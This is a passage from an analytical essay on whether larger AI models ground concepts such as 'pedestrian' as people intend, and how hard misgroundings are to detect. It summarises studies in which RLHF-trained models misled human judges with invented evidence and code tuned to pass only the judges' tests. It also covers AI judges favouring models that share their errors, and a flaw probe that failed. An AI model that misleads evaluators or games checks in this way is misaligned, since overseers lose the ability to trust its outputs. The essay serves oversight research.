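The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the models always agree and about k/n if they are unrelated, where n is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, so chance is about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 on that set for the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters. On average, the two models share between one and two of the ten neighbours, which is well above chance but far from a shared representation.

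Part of the rise in similarity scores with model scale comes from the measuring method. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several other similarity measures give unrelated models a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions in their representations. Researchers also commonly report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even when their representations are no more alike.

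Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recalculating the score. They set a threshold that the shuffled data rarely exceeded and made it the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (highest possible score − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure that compares representations as a whole. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

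### How fine is the agreement?

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. A set of only 1,024 items may contain few pictures of cars, so two models can give a car the same neighbours simply because there are few alternatives. In a larger set, the car's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, and both matches would be reasonable.

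When the team enlarged the set to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times above chance, so the models share some structure. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets, so the larger number of items can't explain the whole fall. When the team instead fixed the number of neighbours at 1% of the items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, which suggests that the original experiment and the analysis by Gröger and colleagues both measured broad categories.

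Another experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions narrowed the gap between language and vision models only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, though they should have kept narrowing it if the language models had lacked only visual detail. Koepke and colleagues also correlated the models' full lists of distances between items. Agreement between vision and language models reached 51–58% of the level between two vision models, and 77–85% within single ImageNet classes. They sum up their results by saying that the models share coarse structure but not fine structure. The figure for single classes fits that summary less well, since telling one dog from another is a fine distinction.

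Researchers disagree about whether agreement still rises as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models to see whether the trend among older models predicted agreement for newer ones. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for anything worse. R² was 0.49 when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text and 0.30 when they measured it by how well a model completes everyday scenarios, so the trend partly continued. When they used four tests of knowledge and reasoning instead, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, and agreement seemed to have levelled off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that agreement between vision and language remains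 well below agreement between models of the same kind.

More scale may not close that gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) reports that existing vision and language representations are "linearly unalignable", meaning that no linear transformation turns one into the other. Gideoni and colleagues trace this to the data, so they expect the mismatch to persist at any scale. They found that vision-language models built on better aligned components had fewer of the known failures, which suggests that the mismatch has practical consequences.

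For groundings, these results support only a modest version of the claim about natural categories. Models trained on very different material seem to agree that cars are unlike dogs, which makes highly idiosyncratic concepts less likely. But the misgroundings that matter for the comparison with concept shortcuts can be much smaller, such as a mistake about whether "pedestrian" includes someone sitting in a stationary wheelchair at the kerb. The neighbour score doesn't test for such mistakes, because it never involves applying a word to anything.

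### What identical predictions determine

A separate line of theory starts from the predictions of language models instead of their similarity judgements. Most language models represent the text so far, x, as a list of d numbers, f(x), and each possible next word, y, as another list, g(y). (Strictly, y is a token, which may be only part of a word.) The probability of y depends on multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

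p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma asked in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021) how much two models of this form can differ internally if they always make the same predictions.

Call the second model's lists f′ and g′. Comparing each word with a fixed reference word, y₀, removes Z. If the two models give the same probabilities, then for every word and every text

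f(x)·( g(y) − g(y₀) ) = f′(x)·( g′(y) − g′(y₀) )

Now choose d words for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) all point in independent directions, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix L. Stacking the second model's differences for the same words gives L′. The d equations become L f(x) = L′ f′(x), so

f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x) = A f′(x)

The same matrix A works for every text, so the two representations can differ only by a linear map, which may rotate, stretch or mix the numbers. The map is reversible if the first model's representations of texts also spread out in all d directions.

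This is a strong result, but it doesn't give any of the numbers a human meaning. For example, in model A with d = 2, the first number might track pedestrians and the second red lights. Model B could use the sum of those two numbers as its first number and keep the second unchanged. It would make the same predictions if each word's list (a, b) were replaced with (a, b − a). If model A's list for "pedestrian" is (2, 0), model B's is (2, −2).

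| The text mentions | Model A | Model B | Score for "pedestrian" in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| A red light | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 |

Model B's first number responds to both pedestrians and red lights, like the misgrounded concept in the self-driving car. Both models predict every word equally well, and subtracting model B's second number from its first gives a value that tracks pedestrians alone. An engineer who labelled the first number "pedestrian" would misread model B, but model B would still use the word correctly. A few labelled examples could reveal the right combination, but with thousands of dimensions, finding one direction exactly may take thousands of independent examples unless some further assumption narrows the search.

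The example also complicates the evidence on convergence. In model A, the lists for a pedestrian and a red light are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. In model B it is about 0.71. Two models can therefore make identical predictions but differ in which texts are neighbours, so low agreement about neighbours doesn't prove that models have learned different things. This is one reason to give extra weight to the result on linear maps by Gideoni and colleagues.

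*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) later dropped the requirement that the words vary in every direction. It also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear regularities appear either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such regularity is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Whether a model has a regularity of this kind therefore depends on its predictions rather than on which training run produced it.

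Liu and colleagues go further in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025). They assume that discrete, human-interpretable concepts generate the text, and show that a model trained to predict that text would approximately represent the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text, up to an invertible linear map. This result comes closest to what defenders of scale need, but it assumes the human concepts from the start. If some writers use "pedestrian" for anyone outside a car and others only for people on foot, the theorem gives a model no way to identify which concept a particular developer has in mind.

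All these results compare models with each other or with the process that generated the text. Two models with the same misgrounding would satisfy Roeder, Metz and Kingma's theorem just as two models without one would. The basic theorem also applies only when the models' predictions match exactly. A difference that affects only rare words hardly changes the average prediction error, so two very good models could still represent those words differently.

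### Comparing models with people

If convergence between models isn't enough, we can also compare them with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that a broad set of separately trained vision and language models converge on distinctions that also match human judgements. Xu and colleagues' study of word ratings, described earlier, found a similar match for features with little connection to the senses or movement, but a weaker one for sensory and motor features.

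*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Chen Shani and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' categories with human ones. The human data came from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, for example how typical a robin is as a bird. The models ranged from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The team clustered the models' word representations and measured how far the clusters overlapped with the human categories. The overlap was well above chance, but model size predicted it poorly. BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters, matched or outperformed many far larger ones. The models' similarity scores correlated only weakly with people's typicality ratings.

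This is evidence, though not very strong, against a simple rule that larger models have more humanlike concepts. The team mainly used the representations of single words before the model had processed any context, and a large model may process meaning mostly in later layers. BERT was also trained differently, by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. A model might behave quite differently when someone asks it whether an olive is a fruit. In the experiments by Stein and colleagues, for instance, larger prompted models were usually better at extracting concepts.

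Matching human similarity judgments also doesn't rule out misgrounding. Two people can agree that a minibus is more like a bus than a bicycle but disagree about whether it may use the bus lane. A test of grounding therefore has to check where the category's boundary lies.

### What predicts text and what people intend

The main objection to relying on scale is that models may converge on each other, or on whatever best predicts text, without converging on what people intend. Three 2026 papers make related criticisms of the Platonic hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, isn't a representation at all, so representations can't converge on it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the shared target would be, and that the similarity between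 models depends on the test data as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* addresses content most directly, warning that without a criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis may count a spurious correlation as a genuine representation.

There is a good argument that scale favours the intended groundings of most everyday words. People write to tell each other things, so what they mean is the main reason the text looks as it does. A model that predicts "pedestrian" very well has learned a great deal about what people mean by it. Larger models can also learn from rarer cases. Suppose two groundings differ on one word in a billion, and the wrong one makes that word 100 times less probable. The right grounding reduces the average error, measured in natural logarithms, by only about 0.000000005 per word. A small model would probably use its limited capacity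 elsewhere, while a larger one might have room for the distinction.

How well this reply works depends on what people have written. Many people call spiders insects. A language model has to predict "insect" from some writers and "arachnid" from a biologist, so it needs to represent both what spiders are and what different people call them. A capable model can probably do both. But better prediction doesn't determine which it will use when a stranger asks how many insects are in a photograph, and later training may push it either way.

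With vague words, the text contains disagreement rather than error, since some people would call a skateboarder a pedestrian and others wouldn't. A model that learned the exact proportion of people who use the word each way would predict text perfectly, but that wouldn't settle whether a car that must apply one traffic code should treat the skateboarder as a pedestrian. If the code defines the term, a large enough collection of text may include the definition, but the model also has to apply it instead of the more common use.

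The reply is weakest for cases nobody has written about. Suppose a company sends a two-legged delivery robot with a human outline across a street, and no existing text discusses such a machine. A grounding of "pedestrian" based on shape includes the robot, while one based on being a person excludes it. Both predict all existing text equally well, so the text gives no evidence for one over the other, as with any reasoning shortcut. Which one the model learns depends on how it tends to generalise, and the experiments on convergence give little reason to expect agreement at that level of detail. Both groundings are also fairly natural. The people who write the traffic rules have to choose between them, and text written before they choose can't contain their decision, however much of it there is.

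## Does greater capability make misgrounding harder to notice?

If a model's concept of "pedestrian" is wrong only for two-legged delivery robots, testing it on ordinary streets won't reveal the error. The counterargument that greater capability makes misgrounding harder to notice is based on cases like this.

Pretraining, varied data and extra tasks tend to remove common mistakes first, so the remaining misgroundings show up mainly in cases that people rarely write about or think to test. A more capable model also makes fewer of the unrelated mistakes that might make a reader suspicious, and it uses the misgrounded word in fluent reasoning where each step follows from the last. Misgroundings may therefore become less common, but people may notice a smaller share of them.

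The first half of this argument needs little evidence, because any filter lets through the mistakes it can't detect. The second half depends on how well people and other models detect mistakes, which researchers can measure.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose the intended concept and the model's concept differ on a share d of cases. If someone picks n cases at random and checks them, the chance of seeing at least one difference is

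1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d), which is about 3/d when d is small. The last column of the table assumes five minutes per check.

| Share of cases that differ (d) | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The last row amounts to more than a year of full-time work for one concept.

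These figures assume that the person checks the concept as well as the answer. In the self-driving example, perhaps one frame in ten shows a pedestrian and no red light. Someone who compares the reported concepts with the frames will probably catch the error within 29 checks, but someone who checks only whether the car stopped will never catch it, because the decision is always right.

Each check also needs a judge who knows what the concept should cover. A judge who overlooks half of the differences needs about twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem when differences are rare. If d is 0.01% and the judge wrongly objects to 1% of correct uses, 29,956 checks will produce about 300 false alarms and three real differences, which someone then has to tell apart. For the delivery robot, the judge has no right answer to compare with until the people who write the traffic rules choose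 one.

### Comparing models that learned different shortcuts

People can notice that two models disagree without knowing which is right. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned this into a method for finding untrustworthy concepts. The method, called bears, trains several concept extractors for the same task, one after another, and rewards each new one for

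fit to the answers + γ₁ × (difference from the group's average concepts) + γ₂ × (uncertainty about its own concepts)

γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms. The difference between extractors is measured by KL divergence, which many training recipes use to keep a model near its starting point but which here pushes the extractors apart. Because the first term requires each extractor to get the answers right, the easiest way for an extractor to be different is to find another shortcut.

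In the driving task, one extractor might classify both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another classifies both as pedestrians. For either input, their average gives each of the two concepts a probability of one half. Both extractors recognise green lights correctly, so the average still gives those a high probability. An engineer who sees only the average can therefore tell which concepts to distrust without any concept labels.

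A single extractor usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, as Marconato and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview. In the XOR task with the input 1 and 0, for example, an extractor could get the right answer by reading both bits correctly or by flipping both. To represent the ambiguity, it would have to give each reading half the probability. But most extractors treat the two concepts as independent, so a 50% chance for each bit also gives a quarter of the probability to 1 and 1 and another quarter to 0 and 0, which both lead to the wrong answer. The extractor can only avoid these combinations by putting all its probability on one reading.

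The team tested bears on the dashcam data and on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, where the training examples fixed only the meaning of 0. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The table shows this error on concepts for DeepProbLog alone, in a standard ensemble, and with bears.

| Method | Digits, familiar sums | Digits, new sums | Driving |
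|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Standard ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| bears | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

With bears, the model was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. The remaining error is still large, especially for driving, so the uncertainty is useful as a warning but doesn't reliably measure how wrong a concept is. It can also help people choose which examples to label. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling the concepts with the highest uncertainty under bears raised concept accuracy above 90% with 50 requests, while two other ways of choosing examples levelled off at about 75%.

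Comparing finished language models is more like using the standard ensemble, which also combines several extractors but doesn't train them to learn different shortcuts that fit K. That ensemble helped much less. Companies train their models separately, but they don't deliberately give them different groundings, and much of their training text probably overlaps.

Comparing models is less likely to reveal an ambiguity in grounding if they share a linguistic prior that favors one grounding. Suppose five models must each settle on one of two groundings that fit the evidence equally well. If each model is equally likely to learn either one, all five will agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so a comparison will nearly always reveal the ambiguity. If a shared linguistic prior makes each model 99% likely to learn the same grounding, all five will agree about 95% of the time, whether or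 not people intended that grounding.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

A high rate of agreement between two models doesn't by itself show that they make the same mistakes, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

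CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such models and 1 for models that always agree.

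Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.813. The table shows how different amounts of overlap would affect someone using the second model to catch the first one's errors.

| Overlap between the models' errors | CAPA | First model's errors that the second disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces | 0 | 97% |
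| Half the errors are identical | 0.46 | 50% |
| All the errors are identical | 1 | 0% |

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two broad collections of multiple-choice questions, models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Converging internal representations might produce such a trend, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

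Errors in the benchmarks could explain some of the similarity. If an answer key is wrong, capable models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the measure will count their agreement as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that misunderstands a word in the same way as the model it is judging has no basis for marking the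 resulting answer wrong.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as further evidence that errors become more alike as models grow more capable. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, though the models made few errors overall. Shared training data could explain this, but the evidence is indirect.

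None of these studies tests whether the models share a wrong concept. Two models can choose the same wrong option because both failed to recall a fact or were misled by the same phrase. Wu and Xiao's questions about redefined terms come closer to testing this, since the answers depended on what a word meant. The two models Wu and Xiao compared tended to fail on the same questions, so using one to check the other would have missed many errors that an independent model would have caught.

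### What human judges miss

People learned language partly through seeing and doing things, so they may notice mistakes that models share. Two studies from 2024 suggest that people also miss many of these mistakes.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday text tasks. They sorted each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, where an avoidant response declined to answer or made no sense as an answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions were right more often. They also avoided fewer questions, often giving a plausible wrong answer instead.

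In a separate experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, and could say they were unsure. They could tell which questions were hard but didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder. Both the models and the people made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both tasks are simple to verify. With an anagram, for example, anyone can check whether a word uses the right letters. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better.

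That study compared different models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve of. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, along with the model's argument for it.
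- In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

The team rewarded the reading model using either ratings from this kind of task or general preferences from a public chatbot website. For programming, they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

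| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve more of the models' answers overall, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer checking these programs than those written before the training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

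If the reading rates also applied to misused concepts, judges would need more checks to notice them. When d is 1%, a perfect judge needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of noticing a difference. A judge who misses 41.0% of the differences needs 507, and one who misses 65.1% needs 857.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these models misled people much less often. Outcome-reward training uses the same kind of signal, so it may avoid much of this problem wherever a program can verify the answers. But it still doesn't reward the model for using its concepts correctly to reach the answer.

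Both studies used old models. The most recent ones in the first study were versions of GPT-4, and those in the second had 7 billion parameters, so we can't use the exact rates to estimate how often people overlook errors by current models. The increase occurred because the reward depended on a judge who could be fooled, and that reason may still apply.

Both studies measured plausible errors rather than misgrounding. A program can fail on an unusual input even if the model that wrote it interpreted every word in the instructions correctly. To measure whether people notice misgrounding, researchers would have to show them reasoning that reaches the right answer but applies a word to the wrong things, and count how many object. Readers would probably find misgrounding harder to spot than a wrong answer, because a correct result gives them less reason to recheck the text. Even careful readers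 depend on the text being informative, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

### Are the remaining failures systematic?

The counterargument assumes that a capable model misapplies its concept consistently. If its failures were mostly random, people could expose many of them by asking the same question again. Hägele and colleagues tested how consistent models' errors are by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

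error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the correct one, and variance is how much its responses differ from each other. The team defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose responses vary but average out to the correct one has an incoherence of 1.

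Hägele and colleagues found that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer they reasoned, across science questions, programming and safety tests. The effect of size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

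Some practical failures fit this description. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment and found that several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed entirely on another of their three runs. A single trial could have made these models look excellent, but repeating it was enough to reveal the problem.

For misgrounding, however, the result on easy questions may matter more than the result on hard ones, because applying an everyday word is usually easy. On easy tasks, the errors that remained in larger models were the more consistent ones. This also makes the study easier to reconcile with the finding that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, since two models can regularly share an error only if each makes it regularly.

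Averaging a model's answers can also change the kind of error that remains. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Suppose a model's error is 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance and 0.02 is squared bias. Averaging eight answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and the total error to 0.03. The model would be much more accurate, but two-thirds of its remaining error would be systematic, compared with one-fifth before, so asking the question again would reveal less of it.

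The study also has two limits that matter for the comparison with concept shortcuts. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into cases where the model fails to do what training rewarded and cases where training rewarded the wrong thing. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but worry that it could dominate in capable models whenever the training objective is poorly specified. A reward for right answers is poorly specified in this sense if people also care what the concepts mean. The benchmarks also recorded only wrong answers, so a reasoning shortcut that led to the right answer would have added nothing to bias or variance.

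Inconsistent answers could still be a useful sign of misgrounding in some cases. If a model has learned from its training text that people disagree about whether a skateboarder is a pedestrian, it may answer differently each time, so repeating the question would work a little like a bears ensemble. But the neuro-symbolic predictors in the bears experiments were highly confident about concepts they had misgrounded, so consistent answers can't rule out misgrounding.

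### Finding rare cases on purpose

The figure of 29,956 checks applies to someone who picks cases at random. An engineer who suspects that the model's "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians can take a picture with both, edit out the light, and see whether the model still reports a red light. Because she made the change, she knows the correct answer. One pair of pictures can reveal a confusion that might take hundreds of random checks to find.

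It is hard to know which confusions to suspect. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs, a manageable number to test if software can create the pictures automatically. But testing every pair only finds confusions between concepts on the list, which might not include delivery robots.

Capable models can help extend the list. An engineer could ask several of them for cases where people might disagree about the word "pedestrian", and they might suggest skateboarders, wheelchair users and robots. A model doesn't need to apply the word correctly to make useful suggestions. Suppose the intended and actual concepts differ on 0.01% of all cases, and all the differences fall within a category that makes up 1% of cases. Once somebody names that category and tests only cases from it, d rises to 1% and the number of checks needed falls from 29,956 to 299.

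The best checker may not be the most capable model. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models improved most when their original mistakes differed from those of the smaller models. The team then examined questions that a smaller model got right but a larger one still got wrong after training on correct labels. When the larger model was trained on the smaller one's labels instead, it answered 42% of these questions correctly. A weaker model can therefore contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks, which makes it useful as a checker if the two were trained differently enough.

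Another option is to look inside the network, but a method that detects a deliberately planted fault may miss one that arises by itself. Other researchers had used a probe to detect flawed code from a model trained to write it, and the probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried the probe on programs from the RLHF-trained model, it did no better than guessing.

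### Fewer errors or harder ones?

Even if the remaining misgroundings are harder to find, people may be better off with them than with a larger number of obvious ones. If d falls from 1% to 0.01%, a model will misapply the concept about once in 10,000 uses instead of 100 times.

The total harm also depends on how many misuses occur before someone notices. Suppose people check one use in every 1,000 and recognise every misuse they check. On average, the first misuse they catch will be the thousandth, whatever the value of d. This takes 100,000 uses when d is 1% and ten million when d is 0.01%. Rarer misuses therefore take longer to discover, but no more of them occur before discovery.

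The number of misuses that occur before anyone catches one does increase if each misuse is harder to notice. If fluent reasoning leads a judge to overlook half of the misuses, twice as many will occur before one is caught. If people trust a capable model enough to check only one use in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, ten times as many will. The counterargument is therefore stronger as a claim about how people respond to capable models than as a claim about rarity alone.

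How often errors occur can also change without any change in the model. A concept that goes wrong only for delivery robots causes no errors in a city that has none. If a company then introduced thousands within a few months, errors could become common just as quickly, and people who had gone years without seeing one might by then have stopped checking.
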